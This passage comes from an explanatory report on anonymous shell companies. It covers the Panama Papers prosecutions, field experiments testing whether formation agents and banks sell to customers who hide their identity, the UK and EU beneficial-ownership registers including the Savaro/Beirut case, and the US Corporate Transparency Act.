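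Panama's attorney general had Mossack and Fonseca arrested in February 2017, and they spent several months in jail before making bail. Prosecutors alleged that the firm had created shell companies to hide criminal money. Part of the case concerned Lava Jato, or Car Wash, the Brazilian investigation into bribery involving the state oil company Petrobras. A court acquitted both founders and 37 other people in a separate money-laundering case in 2022, according to ABC News' *Judge acquits 28 people accused in Panama Papers case*.

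The main trial took 85 hours in April 2024, with 27 witnesses. Fonseca died in May, which ended the case against him. On 28 June, Judge Baloísa Marquínez acquitted all 28 remaining defendants, including Mossack, as ICIJ reported in *Panama Papers trial concludes with all defendants absolved of money laundering charge*.

She acquitted the defendants mainly because of how the prosecution had handled its evidence. Police had raided the firm in April 2016 and obtained data from its servers, so the prosecution did not have to rely on the journalists' copy. But prosecutors submitted the electronic records on paper, and according to JURIST's *Panama court acquits all defendants in "Panama Papers" and "Car wash" cases* (2024), the records did not meet the standards for chain of custody, the record of who has held a piece of evidence and whether anyone could have altered it. In the Lava Jato part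 of the case, the judge also found that it could not be established that illicit money from Brazil had entered Panama's financial system to be hidden there.

Panama's new president welcomed the acquittals and called the original reporting a "hoax", while legal experts told ICIJ that the acquittals raised questions about the country's progress against corruption (*Panama's new president labels Panama Papers a 'hoax'*, 2024). The acquittals don't show that the reporting was a hoax. The judge excluded much of the electronic evidence because prosecutors could not vouch for how they had kept it, and did not find that the firm's emails were fake.

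On 10 August 2026 an appeal court upheld the acquittals in a 118-page ruling, for reasons that went beyond custody. The court held that testimony that the firm skipped due diligence was not enough to prove money laundering, and that trading in companies was not a crime. It also found that prosecutors had not shown that Mossack and Fonseca knew the money their firm received came from corruption in Brazil. Regulators can fine a firm for not asking questions about its customers, but not knowing the answers makes it harder to convict the people who run the firm of laundering those customers' money.

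Authorities have had more success with banks. In July 2026 Swedbank and its New York subsidiary agreed to pay $50 million to settle the last US investigation into a money-laundering case connected with the leak (Cota, 2026, *Swedbank fined $50 million by New York authorities over Panama Papers revelations*). The penalty was more than Mossack Fonseca billed in 2013.

### Was Mossack Fonseca typical?

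Mossack Fonseca's business model was common. The law firms behind the Kinsky Foundation and Pinochet's companies also took orders from a bank and relied on the bank to know who the customer was. The Panama Papers also exposed a network of people close to Vladimir Putin that had moved at least $2 billion through banks and offshore companies. Mossack Fonseca registered many of those companies, but a rival Panamanian firm was the registered agent for one company that took over dozens of the network's loans. The rival said it had followed the law and had not known of any concerns until the news stories appeared.

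The Pandora Papers, which ICIJ published in 2021, are a better test because they came from 14 providers instead of one. They showed politicians and other wealthy people buying much the same products from other agents. The leak is still having effects. Starkman (2026), in *Cyprus anti-corruption watchdog refers former president to prosecutors*, reported on an investigation into possible abuse of power by Nicos Anastasiades that also named his former law firm, though a referral to prosecutors is far from a conviction.

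The figures of 70% and 75% come from one firm's internal records during a crisis, so they may not be typical of other agents. An agent that dealt directly with its customers might have identified far more of the owners.

Leaked files are good evidence of what people inside a firm did and knew, because those people wrote most of the contents for colleagues, not the public. In the Nevada case, the emails cast doubt on sworn testimony, which no company register could have done. But the files don't show how common abuse was, even at Mossack Fonseca. ICIJ found at least 33 people and companies on US blacklists among those the firm had worked with. That number is a minimum, because nobody can check an owner against a blacklist without knowing the owner's name.

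The published stories have the opposite bias. Reporters searched millions of documents for presidents, billionaires and drug traffickers, and had no reason to write about an engineer with a patent. The firm itself may also not be typical. It was one of the largest sellers in the world and had a long record of moving its business when a jurisdiction tightened its rules. A small agent forming companies for local builders may have had very different customers.

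## How readily do formation agents sell to buyers who hide who they are?

For *Global Shell Games*, the political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as customers who wanted secrecy. They emailed 3,773 formation agents in 182 countries, 7,466 emails in all, and asked what identification the agents required. In 22% of the replies, the agent offered to form a company without any identification.

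### The first experiment

Many countries don't license formation agents, so the researchers had no complete list to work from. They searched Google for agents in every country, using terms such as "company formation" and "business law". This missed agents without a website, but most foreign customers wouldn't have found those agents either. Of the agents they found, 1,785 were in the United States. The researchers tested all but 63 of these separately and put those 63 in an international sample with agents from other countries.

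The researchers invented 21 consultants who wanted a company to limit liability, reduce taxes and keep their affairs confidential. In the low-risk version of the email, the consultant came from one of eight rich countries with little perceived corruption, such as Norway or New Zealand. In the corruption version, he came from a country such as Uzbekistan or Equatorial Guinea and advised on government procurement. In the terrorism version, he was a citizen of Lebanon, Pakistan, Palestine or Yemen who worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities. Other versions added a sentence to the low-risk email, for example to mention the FATF rule on identifying customers or to offer extra money for confidentiality. They assigned the versions at random, so any difference in the answers too large to be chance must have come from the email.

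Two people independently classified each reply. An agent complied with the international standard if it asked for a certified copy of a government photo ID, usually a notarised passport page. It partly complied if it asked for something weaker, such as an ordinary scan, and failed if it offered a company without asking for any identification. The remaining agents refused the business or didn't answer.

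*Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) later gave totals for a slightly smaller set of 7,146 emails. Agents ignored 4,365 of them and refused 747. They asked for some identification in 1,418 cases and for none in 616, which is 22% of replies. The original study's headline figure is higher, with 48% of replies falling short of the standard, because it also counts agents that asked for a passport scan but didn't insist on a certified one.

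About 61% of the emails got no reply. Ignoring a suspicious customer can be a way of screening him out, so the researchers checked whether the agents that had never replied would answer a harmless email asking only whether they were still in business. More than 90% ignored that as well, so most of them probably don't answer strangers' emails whatever the risk. But some of the silence was a reaction to the customer, since in the international sample 45% of agents ignored the low-risk consultant and 58% ignored the one who looked like a terrorist financier.

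### Rich countries did worse than tax havens

The researchers summarised their results in a "Dodgy Shopping Count", the average number of agents a customer would have to approach before one offered a company without requiring identification. A high count is good, and both refusals and silence raise it. The count was 7.8 for rich countries, 12 for developing countries and 25.2 for tax havens. Agents in Jersey, the Cayman Islands and the Bahamas never made such an offer. American incorporation services did so more readily than agents in any country except Kenya.

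Low response rates can make a country's agents look stricter than they are. In the US sample, agents ignored 77% of the emails, in many cases probably because they served only local customers. Among those that replied, 41.5% asked for no identification, compared with 16.5% in the international sample. Only 10 of the 1,722 American agents asked for a certified document. Agents in Wyoming, Delaware and Nevada, the states where agents most often sell to foreigners, were among the most likely to supply an untraceable company.

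Allred, Findley and colleagues, in *Anonymous shell companies*, also found that firms in rich countries complied less than those in developing ones, using 1,639 firms from the same research programme. Cost is unlikely to be the reason, since firms in poorer countries complied more. Findley, Gullo and colleagues point to the pressure that large economies had put on tax havens to tighten their laws. They compared agents' behaviour with a database of those laws and found that places with stricter written rules tended to have more compliant agents. They call the relationship relatively strong, but the legal scores explained only about 17% of the variation.

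These results seem to conflict with Mossack Fonseca's record in the British Virgin Islands, but the difference may be due to who contacted the agents. The researchers wrote as people who wanted companies for themselves, while most of Mossack Fonseca's orders came through intermediaries. A formation agent could therefore demand a passport from every stranger who emailed and still have thousands of companies whose owners it had never identified.

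### How many enquiries would it take?

The Dodgy Shopping Count is an average, so a customer who approaches that many agents may still find none willing to sell without identification. If a share *p* of agents ask for no identification, the chance of finding at least one among *n* agents is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. In the international sample *p* was 8.4%, which gives a count of 1 ÷ 0.084, or about 12. A customer who writes to 12 agents therefore has about a 65% chance of at least one such offer. Writing to 8 agents gives roughly even odds, and writing to 35 gives about 95%.

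Based on the published counts, 12 enquiries to agents in rich countries would succeed about 81% of the time, compared with about 38% in tax havens. The formula assumes that each agent's answer is independent of the others, which is reasonable for agents picked at random from a large group but less so for a handful in one town with the same regulator.

The experiment also measured offers made by email, not completed sales. The researchers bought nothing. When an agent told them what it required, they thanked it and said their needs had been met. Some agents might have asked for a passport once the customer was ready to pay, which would make the true *p* lower. Sharman (2010) had gone further in a much smaller study, *Shopping for Anonymous Shell Companies*, by trying to form companies without proof of identity and then open bank accounts for them. Everything in the large experiment happened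 by email, so an agent couldn't have told whether a human was writing.

### Did suspicious customers get different answers?

FATF tells agents to take more care with riskier customers. If they did, the corruption and terrorism emails should have produced more refusals and more demands for certified documents. This is what happened in the international sample:

| Customer | Emails | No reply | Refused | Wanted certified ID | Wanted weaker ID | Wanted no ID |
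|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 1,118 | 44.9% | 11.1% | 18.9% | 16.5% | 8.7% |
| Corruption risk | 429 | 53.6% | 8.4% | 15.2% | 14.0% | 8.9% |
| Terrorism risk | 425 | 58.1% | 10.1% | 15.3% | 11.1% | 5.4% |
| Offered extra money | 381 | 49.9% | 12.3% | 14.2% | 17.6% | 6.0% |

The corruption-risk consultant got fewer replies than the low-risk one, but was about as likely to get an offer with no identification. Among agents that replied, 19% required no documents from him, compared with 16% for the low-risk consultant. He also met fewer demands for certified ID, although the rules are meant to make checks stricter for riskier customers.

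An apparent link to terrorism made more difference. It cut the share of emails that led to an offer without identification from 8.7% to 5.4%. The Dodgy Shopping Count, the average number of agents a customer would have to approach to get such an offer, rose from 11.5 to 18.5. One agent still asked such a customer whether he wanted to form his company anonymously and added, "We can do that for an extra $25."

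When buyers offered more money, fewer agents asked for certified documents, but the share that asked for nothing didn't rise. Reminding agents of the FATF rule made almost no difference, and neither did mentioning penalties in the international sample. In the United States, however, mentioning enforcement by the Internal Revenue Service (the tax authority) reduced the share of emails that drew an offer without identification from 11.1% to 7.6%. Agents seem to have worried more about an authority that could take action against them than about an international body.

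### The second round

Between 2019 and 2021 the researchers repeated the exercise with a pool of about 7,000 agents. They sent 20,079 emails and received 6,244 replies, according to Nielson and Sharman, who used the data for their study of nominees. Agents refused in 2,871 replies and were willing to do business in the other 3,373. In 1,454 of those 3,373 replies, or 43%, they required neither photo ID nor a personal visit from the company's owner.

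The researchers had changed the test, so the results don't reliably show a sharp decline. An agent now failed if it asked for a passport without specifying that it must be the owner's. The requests also differed, since more than two-thirds of the emails were part of a study of access to bank accounts.

For a fairer comparison, Findley and colleagues separated out roughly 5,400 emails that resembled the original ones. Offers with no identification rose from 8.7% to 10% of emails, and demands for certified documents fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. Refusals rose from 10.5% to 14.5%. The Dodgy Shopping Count fell from 11 to 10, a change they consider perhaps too small to be meaningful. The two pools of agents also differed, because the second search was more thorough and some firms, including Mossack Fonseca, had closed in between. Still, the results showed no sign that agents had become more careful,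 even though governments had spent the decade tightening their rules on company ownership.

### Nominees nobody had asked for

None of the emails mentioned nominees, but 473 of the replies did. Nielson and Sharman divide this by the 3,373 replies from agents willing to do business and report that 14% offered a nominee service unprompted. Their breakdown shows that 75 of the 473 mentions came in refusals. Without those, the figure is 398 out of 3,373, or about 12%.

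Some of these agents were only explaining local law. The researchers searched the replies for keywords and counted "local director" and "resident director" as well as "nominee". The highest rates were in Singapore, where 43 of 60 willing agents mentioned such services, and Australia, where 20 of 28 did. In Cyprus, 43 of 89 did. Singapore and Australia both require a resident director, so agents there would probably have offered Ana one routinely.

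In another respect, 12% may be too low. In *A Field Experiment on Regulatory Compliance in the Finance Industry*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2020) planned for some of the emails to come from existing companies that only needed an account. An agent had less reason to suggest a director to these companies than to somebody forming a new one.

Agents that asked for the owner's identification mentioned nominees in 15% of replies, compared with 8% for agents that didn't ask. An agent can do both by keeping a copy of Ana's passport in its files, where the police can ask for it, and putting somebody else's name on the public register. Nielson and Sharman find this somewhat encouraging, because most agents that offered nominees were at least recording who the owner was.

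Agents were no more likely to mention nominees to riskier customers. They mentioned nominees in response to 1.8% of emails that insisted on secrecy and said the owner would not reveal his identity, compared with 2.0% of emails without that demand. (These percentages are low because they include emails that agents ignored.) The researchers also sent 486 emails using names that differed only by a middle initial from those of people on a US sanctions list. Agents mentioned nominees in response to 1.2% of these emails and 2.1% of the low-risk ones, but with so few emails using these names, the gap could easily be chance. One agent offered a customer of this kind a shelf company with nominees and an open bank account, and asked for no proof of identity.

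Agents took some account of risk. Findley, Nielson and Sharman reported in *Behavioral Institutionalism* (2021) that a demand for secrecy led more agents to ignore the email and fewer to offer a service without identifying the owner. Customers linked to corrupt countries also got fewer such offers, unlike in the first experiment. More agents ignored customers with the terrorism profile, but the profile otherwise changed little.

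### The test of banks

A shell company can't do much with money until it has a bank account, so the researchers tested banks as well. They set up real companies in places with different reputations, including Australia, Delaware, the British Virgin Islands, Papua New Guinea and Bangladesh. Research assistants then sent 15,563 emails under their own names to about 5,000 banks, asking to open an account. Everything in the basic email was true, but it didn't mention the study.

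Banks answered 22.7% of the emails. Companies linked to terrorism risk, and those that demanded secrecy, were refused more often and were less likely to get any reply. The other risk signals had little effect, and whether a company reported $500,000 or $30 million of business made no significant difference. Banks seemed to decide whether they wanted a customer and then ask everyone they accepted much the same questions, whereas FATF wants them to investigate risky customers more closely. Before the results came in, the researchers asked 116 scholars to predict them, and the scholars expected banks to be much more sensitive to risk than they were.

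The researchers attribute this to large organisations handling new accounts by routine. A clerk can easily check that a passport copy has been supplied, but working out whether its holder owns the company takes judgment. In about a third of the replies that requested identification, the bank didn't specify that it had to be the owner's. Such a bank might accept the passport of a nominee who knew nothing about the business.

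The 2021 draft called banks "remarkably insensitive to risk", but the abstract of the final study, published with Findley, Nielson and Sharman in *Replication Data for Banking Bad?*, describes them as moderately responsive, with small effects. The later description fits the extra refusals better.

The emails also can't show how many accounts the banks would have opened, because a bank that sounds relaxed in its first reply may become much stricter when the application arrives. The 2020 plan was to open some accounts, move money between them and send a former white-collar crime investigator to make enquiries in person in seven financial centres, but *Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024) summarises only the results of the emails.

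### Newer evidence

The second round ended before FATF tightened its standards on nominees and bearer shares in March 2022, so agents may behave differently now. Nobody appears to have published another worldwide test of the agents since.

A smaller test in the Bahamas had a better result, although it covered banks and trust companies rather than formation agents. The central bank hired a specialist firm to email 50 institutions, more than three-quarters of the internationally active ones it supervised. According to Eyewitness News' *Bahamian Banks and Trust companies excel in compliance study*, only 16 responded. Evaluasi (2023), the firm hired, found that none of them offered anonymous access. Each exchange either ended with a proper request for identification or lapsed. The Central Bank of The Bahamas believes it was the first regulator to test a whole class of institutions in this way.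 Sixteen replies are not many, and the Bahamas had already done well in the first experiment, in which its formation agents never offered a company without identification.

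## Have ownership registries revealed who is behind companies?

A beneficial-ownership registry is a government database of the people who ultimately own or control companies. A formation agent's incomplete files matter less if the company has to give its owner's name to the state. Registries have collected a name for most companies, but for years Britain's registry, the best-known public one, published whatever companies submitted. Britain began checking identities in November 2025. EU countries have been closing their registries to the general public.

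### How a registry works

Suppose Ana, the engineer, moves her patent into a British company and owns all the shares. The company must report her to Companies House, the British registrar, as a "person with significant control". Companies House's *Understanding identity verification for people with significant control (PSCs)* (2026) defines this as someone who owns or controls a company. That person might hold more than 25% of the shares or votes, be able to appoint or remove directors, or influence key decisions without formally owning anything. One of the guide's examples is a relative who no longer runs the family business but still approves major financial decisions. EU registers use a similar test with a 25% threshold.

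Hiring nominees shouldn't change whom a company lists in the ownership register. *50,000 UK companies are unlawfully hiding their true owners* (2025), by the think tank Tax Policy Associates, gives the example of an oligarch whose British company is owned by a Panamanian company, which is owned by his personal chef. The British company should still register the oligarch. If he knows he controls it and doesn't disclose this, he faces up to two years in prison and an unlimited fine.

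The British test is based mainly on control, and the person who controls a company may not be the one who benefits from it. If a trustee held the shares for Ana's children, the company would report the trustee, who makes the decisions, but the children, who receive the money, could stay off the register. Finance Uncovered's *There is a serious loophole in the 'beneficial owner' register* argues that the rules were never designed to identify such beneficiaries.

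Anyone can read the British register. Other countries open theirs only to the authorities, or to the authorities and banks. Countries also differ in whether anybody checks an entry before registering it, and for most of the British register's existence nobody did.

### When nobody reaches 25%

A company can follow the rules and still have no one to report. Suppose Ana brings in other people. Two investors each take 20% of the patent company, and a holding company in Panama takes the other 60%. Ana owns 40% of the holding company and four cousins own 15% each. One common method is to multiply the percentages along the chain:

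| Person | Calculation | Share of the patent company |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40% × 60% | 24% |
| Each of four cousins | 15% × 60% | 9% |
| Each of two investors | held directly | 20% |

The shares add up to 100%, and nobody reaches 25%. British law reaches the same result differently. It treats the Panamanian holding company's shares in the patent company as Ana's only if she has a majority stake in the holding company, and she has 40%. The patent company can't list the holding company in her place, because it may list only British companies and those on certain stock exchanges. It can therefore truthfully report that it has nobody to register. If the holding company were British, the patent company would list it, and a reader could look it up and find Ana's 40% stake.

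The control test might still cover Ana. If she can appoint the patent company's directors, or they do what she tells them, the company should report her whatever her percentage. But someone would have to admit this, because the shareholdings don't show it. A 10% threshold would cover Ana and both investors, but not the cousins.

Oxford Law Blogs (2024) called the option of declaring no controller "a significant loophole", on the ground that at least one person must control or influence any functioning firm. That claim seems too strong for a company owned by hundreds of its employees, but a company that doesn't want to name its owner can make the same declaration. In 2018 the campaign group Global Witness found more than 335,000 British companies, roughly 8% of the register, declaring that they had no controller. It also found companies that owned each other in a circle.

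### What FATF requires

FATF's Recommendation 24 sets the international standard for knowing who owns companies. Since its March 2022 revision, it has required information about owners to be up to date and accurate, which FATF's *Public Statement on revisions to R24* (2022) defines as "based on verification". Countries must have a public body hold the information in a registry, or use an alternative that gives the authorities equally efficient access. Thom Townsend, who ran the transparency group Open Ownership, said in its *FATF recommendation 24* that this came close to making central registers compulsory, and he found it hard to see how an alternative could work.

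FATF doesn't want countries to rely on the registry alone. Its *Guidance on Beneficial Ownership of Legal Persons* (2023) reports that, in FATF's country evaluations, countries that combined several sources, such as a registry and the companies' own records, did better at preventing misuse. The FATF standard covers access for the authorities and lets countries decide whether the public can see the information too.

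The revision gives countries three options for dealing with nominees. Under the disclosure option, a nominee must tell the company and the registry who appointed him, as Chambers' *Transparency, licensing or prohibition* explains. This still depends on the nominee telling the truth.

Nielson and Sharman welcomed the new rules but doubted that they would be self-enforcing. They also noted that FATF evaluates one country at a time, while nominee arrangements usually span several. The revision partly addresses this by requiring authorities to consider the risks from foreign companies.

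### False and missing names on the British register

Britain has required companies to report their controllers since 2016. The data are open, so outsiders can look for entries that make no sense. For Jofre and Knobel (2025), in *Insights from the UK's People with Significant Control register*, the data covered about 5.2 million individual owners and 6.1 million companies and other entities. About 20% of the entities had not declared any individual. One person appeared as the beneficial owner of 1,296 entities, which could mean a very large business group or a nominee. Another entity listed 41 owners who each had between 25% and 50% of the votes, or more than 1,000% in total. (British law treats people who hold shares jointly as each holding all of them, so even that entry could have an innocent explanation.)

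The 20% figure does not measure concealment, because a British subsidiary may lawfully list its British parent instead of a person. The full study, Open Ownership's *Insights from the United Kingdom's People with Significant Control register*, acknowledges that the lack of structured data on which company owns which is a major constraint.

Tax Policy Associates found about 50,000 British companies that named a foreign company as their controller. It believes the vast majority were breaking the law, though many probably by mistake, since Companies House's system let them enter a foreign company. The group first counted 65,000 companies, then removed thousands after readers pointed out errors. About 600 of those removed had foreign parents listed on a British stock exchange. Nobody has checked the remaining entries by hand. Prosecutions for breaking the ownership rules fell from 43 in 2016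 to none in 2022, and there were four in the first quarter of 2023.

Studies like these can only find entries that are blank, forbidden or odd. If a company names a real person who isn't its owner, the entry looks the same as an accurate one. Nobody knows how many of these false entries there are, and they are usually discovered only when something else goes wrong.

### Savaro and the Beirut explosion

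On 4 August 2020, ammonium nitrate stored in the port of Beirut exploded and killed more than 200 people. It had been there since the authorities detained the ship carrying it from Georgia to an explosives factory in Mozambique. Reporters soon found that Savaro Ltd, a company registered in London, had chartered the 2,750-tonne shipment in 2013.

Britain's register was supposed to make it easy to identify Savaro's owner. Since 2016 it had listed Marina Psyllou, a Cypriot who was also the company's only director, as the majority owner. But in January 2021 she told Reuters that she was acting for another beneficial owner, whom she could not name. Psyllou owned Interstatus, a Cypriot firm that supplied nominees, and Nielson and Sharman found her listed as an officer of at least 159 companies. They say that she broke British law by standing in for the real owner on the register, but that she was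 very unlikely to be penalized because enforcement was weak and she was in Cyprus.

Psyllou said Interstatus had fully checked all its clients and that, to the best of its knowledge, Savaro had always been dormant. If it did make those checks, the owner's name was on file in Cyprus the whole time the British register showed Psyllou's.

Two senior British parliamentarians called for an investigation. Savaro was being dissolved, which would have left victims with no company to sue, but Companies House stopped the process after the Beirut Bar Association objected, according to The961's *U.K. Just Stopped The Liquidation Of Firm Linked To Beirut Blast*.

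OCCRP's *Ownership of Chemicals that Exploded at Beirut Port Traces Back to Ukraine* (2021) concluded that a Ukrainian businessman, Volodymyr Verbonol, and his partners were behind the supplier, Savaro. The evidence came mostly from outside the register. The website savaro.com shared an email server with the site of a Ukrainian company, also called Savaro, that Verbonol and his partners had set up. A spokesman for the Mozambican factory knew the supplier's boss only as "Mr. Volodymir". The Ukrainian companies denied any involvement in the shipment and said they worked in software and internet marketing. In August 2021, with a lawsuit under way in London, the supplier passed to a Ukrainian lawyer who appeared to be the nominee owner of at least a dozen other companies.

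Open Ownership's *Early impacts of public beneficial ownership registers* presents the case as a success for open data. Two financial crime investigators used the register to trace Psyllou's other companies. They also found that Savaro had shared an address with two companies linked to businessmen sanctioned for their ties to the Syrian government. All three companies had changed address on the same day, and Psyllou's name was on all three forms.

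Open Ownership concedes that this doesn't prove a connection, and it is probably weaker evidence than it looks, because a formation agent that moved office would have filed the same forms on the same day for unconnected customers. Nielson and Sharman warn that professional nominees create false trails of this kind. The register gave reporters a real person to email, who admitted that she wasn't the owner, but it didn't lead them to Verbonol.

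### Britain starts checking identities

The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 gave Companies House the power to question what companies file. Since 18 November 2025, directors and controllers have had to prove who they are, either directly to Companies House or through an authorised agent. Each person receives a code, which they use to link their identity to every company where they have a role. A new company can't register until its directors have done this, and its controllers have 14 days after registration to do the same. Existing companies had a year to comply.

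The Act also regulates formation agents. To verify customers' identities, an agent must be based in the UK, have a British anti-money-laundering supervisor and register as an authorised corporate service provider. Companies House's *Third progress report* (2026) says that by the end of March 2026 these agents had verified 783,000 people, about a fifth of all those with a code. Companies House had suspended 74 agents and struck 56 off the scheme. Outsiders will eventually need the same status to file documents for a company. Identity checks on people who file documents will start no earlier than November 2027, according to Learnsignal's *Companies House Identity Verification* (2026).

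One case in the progress report shows what unsupervised formation agents could do. Three connected firms had helped register more than 11,000 British companies, mainly for customers in China, without doing any anti-money-laundering checks. Many of the companies shared a single address, where post piled up. Companies House has since taken enforcement action against more than half of the companies, and the High Court has wound up the three firms.

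By 11 November 2026, 88.1% of companies had met the identity requirements and another 11.4% were on a route towards compliance or enforcement (Salvador, 2026, *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments*). Many people left it late, and at the end of June only 55% of directors and 42% of controllers had told Companies House of their verified identity (Geary, 2026, *Millions of directors still unverified*).

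The checks and the new powers have exposed a lot of bad data. Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026) reports more than 75,000 corrections to personal details following the identity checks. By March 2026 the registrar had also removed 151,000 registered office addresses to tackle address misuse, and redacted 77,900 incorporation documents containing personal data used without consent. The people who have gained the most are those whose homes had become the official address of a stranger's company, some of whom had been chased for its debts.

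Punishment has been light so far. Companies House sent 983,000 non-compliance letters between November 2025 and May 2026, when 183,000 controllers were in default, according to Spotlight on Corruption's *Fixing Companies House's identity crisis demands strong enforcement* (2026). The Insolvency Service obtained its first convictions over identity verification in September 2026. The three directors received fines of £80, £166 and £307, plus costs, according to the Insolvency Service's *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026). Two had acted as directors without verifying their identities, and the third had let a colleague do so. None seems to have been hiding anything, and both unverified directors had completed the check before the hearing.

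More serious cases go to the Insolvency Service, which can ask a court to close a company. In the year to March 2026, Companies House shared intelligence or made referrals on 231 cases. These led to 19 investigations, and courts wound up five live companies.

An identity check establishes that the person named on the register exists and is who they claim to be. This removes invented people, such as the directors registered as Jesus Christ and Darth Vader, and makes it harder to use a stolen identity. It doesn't establish that the person controls the company. Tax Policy Associates describes how fraudsters recruit real people, often through Facebook, to front companies that they don't control. These people have genuine passports. Psyllou gave the register her own name and presumably had a genuine passport too, so an identity check would probably have confirmed her identity.

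The system also doesn't yet cover limited partnerships or companies that serve as directors of other companies, and Spotlight on Corruption says that in June 2026 the government still had no timeline for including them. The group expects the register to be a main focus when FATF evaluates Britain again in 2027.

### Did fewer people form companies?

If people use a type of company for its secrecy, demand should fall when the secrecy ends. The clearest example is Scottish limited partnerships, which can own property in their own name and did not have to report their controllers until 2017. After the rules changed that June, the rate of new registrations fell by 80%, and by the end of the year it was at its lowest for seven years. Open Ownership considers this strong initial evidence of deterrence, but accepts that other factors may have contributed.

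Some users may have switched to another legal form or another country. Bellingcat's *Scottish Limited Partnerships* (2018) found 53 English limited partnerships acting as the registered controllers of Scottish ones. All 53 were created after the rule took effect and had opaque corporate owners. Bellingcat did not try to count everyone who had switched, so the number of owners who gave up secrecy altogether is unknown.

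Luxembourg saw a similar change. Its public ownership register opened in 2019, and in 2020, for the first time in the country's history, more companies were deregistered than registered, according to Transparency International EU's *Public Access to Beneficial Ownership Registers in the European Union* (2026). The pandemic also began in 2020, so it is hard to say how much the register contributed.

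Britain's identity checks prompted some people to update their companies' records or close the companies. In the fortnight after the checks became compulsory, companies filed 18,200 changes to their controllers, 96% more than a year earlier. Between then and the end of March 2026, Companies House received 139,000 applications to close companies, up 24%. Some of the owners may have been avoiding the check, but it also gave people with forgotten dormant companies a good reason to close them, and a fee change in February may also have affected the number.

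Company formation has not collapsed. Between April and June 2026, people formed 192,287 companies and Companies House struck off 156,515. It would have struck off more if an outage had not interrupted its work in June (Companies House, *Incorporated companies in the UK*, 2026).

### Europe restricts its readers

In 2015, the EU required its members to set up ownership registers. At first, members of the public needed a "legitimate interest" to see them, but a 2018 directive removed that condition. Open registers soon helped reveal who was behind companies. In 2018, for instance, the Czech branch of Transparency International used Slovakia's public register to show that the Czech prime minister at the time was the sole beneficiary of a major agricultural company.

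In November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that unrestricted public access to company ownership registers infringed the fundamental rights to private life and data protection. The case came from Luxembourg, which closed its register, as did several other countries. A sixth anti-money-laundering directive has since given authorities unrestricted access and allowed banks and other regulated firms to look when they check a customer. Everyone else must show a legitimate interest. Transparency International's *Countdown to new EU beneficial ownership rules* explains that the directive presumes journalists, campaign groups and academics have such an interest if their work relates to money laundering or the crimes behind it, so they shouldn't have to justify each search.

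Governments have been slow to put this into practice. *Two months on* (Abbott Pugh, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the European Commission sent formal notices to 18 of the 27 EU member states for missing deadlines on access or failing to report what they had done. Estonia was among them. *Estonia Misses EU Deadline on Company Ownership* (Teige, 2026) reports that its register was still open to anyone in November. Bulgaria also still had free public access, but *България затваря достъпа до действителните собственици на фирмите заради ЕС* (Соколова и Николов, 2026) reported that it would end this by 17 December 2027.

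Kyckr, a company that sells registry data, tested every EU register in July and August 2026. Its *EU UBO register access for obliged entities* reported that people outside the EU could use only 12 of the 27 in practice. Andres Knobel of the Tax Justice Network wrote in *AI, human accountability and company ownership* (ACAMS Today, 2025) that only a few of more than 140 jurisdictions had a public register, and that companies with no human behind them might already exist unnoticed.

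### Privacy and public access

The case for privacy is that most people on a register have done nothing wrong, and nobody can take back their details once they are online. The Court of Justice returned to this issue in September 2026, when 17 minority shareholders challenged a Latvian law that put shareholders' names, identity numbers and contact addresses online, where unidentified users could download them in bulk. The Court of Justice of the EU's *EU law does not require the disclosure of information relating to all* (2026) explains that EU law forbids such unconditional access even when the disclosure serves a recognised public interest. Small shareholders don't control the company, so they have a stronger claim to privacy than beneficial owners.

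Official databases can also leak. Tax Policy Associates reported in March 2026 that for five months a flaw in Companies House's website had exposed directors' home and email addresses and let intruders change companies' details. This is a reason to collect less data and protect it better. Closing the public register would not have prevented the leak, because the home addresses were never meant to be public.

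Supporters of open registers reply that access on request only helps people who already know what to ask for. TaxWatch's *Broken offshore promises undermine the UK's tax system* points out that a tax inspector must already suspect a company to ask about it, whereas someone with the whole register can search for patterns. Global Witness and Tax Policy Associates both found their suspicious entries this way. *For Whose Benefit* (Keatinge and Moiseianko, 2024) argues that access should be as wide as possible if no one outside the company validates the entries. The case for openness should therefore weaken as official checking improves. So far, Britain verifies people's identities but not whether they control the company, and outsiders still do much of the work of checking control.

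A register can publish names without publishing every personal detail. Britain now lets people apply to hide their signature, day of birth and, in most cases, home address. It also has a small-scale test of access on request in its separate register of foreign companies that own UK land, which people have searched more than four million times since 2022. Most of that register's information about trusts isn't public, but since 31 August 2025 anyone who meets the conditions has been able to apply for it. By the end of March 2026, Companies House had received 27 applications and approved eight.

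## What did the US Corporate Transparency Act require, and what is left of it?

The Corporate Transparency Act required most small US companies to tell the Treasury who owned them. It is still law, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States, and it now plans to delete what those companies have already filed. By official estimates, about 32 million companies once had to report, and now only about 20,000 do, all of them foreign.

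### Why Congress passed it

American states had long formed companies without asking who owned them, and many American formation agents didn't ask either. FATF criticised this gap in its evaluations of the United States. In 2019 the director of the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that fights money laundering, called the gap "dangerous and widening", according to BCLP's *New Federal Anti-Crime Rule Requires Millions of Businesses to Report True Ownership*. Banks already had to ask companies about their owners, but a company could buy a house or sign a contract without opening a US bank account.

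Congress put the Act into the annual defence bill. President Trump vetoed the bill, Congress overrode him, and the Act became law on 1 January 2021, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies*.

### What companies had to report

The Act applied to corporations, LLCs (limited liability companies, a flexible US form whose owners are called members) and similar entities created by filing a document with a state. It also applied to foreign companies registered to do business in a state. FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirements* (2022), the rule implementing the Act, required all these companies to identify two groups of people.

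The first group was the beneficial owners, meaning any individual who held at least 25% of the company or had substantial control over it, for example as a senior officer. A nominee didn't count, so the company had to report the person he was acting for. FinCEN expected every company to have at least one individual in substantial control, so a company couldn't declare that it had nobody to report, the way hundreds of thousands of British companies have.

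The second group was the "company applicants", meaning the person who filed the formation papers and anyone who had directed that person to file them. Only companies created or registered from 2024 onward had to report applicants. When a formation agent had done the work, the applicant would usually be someone at the agency, so an investigator would have a person to question even if the owner's name was false.

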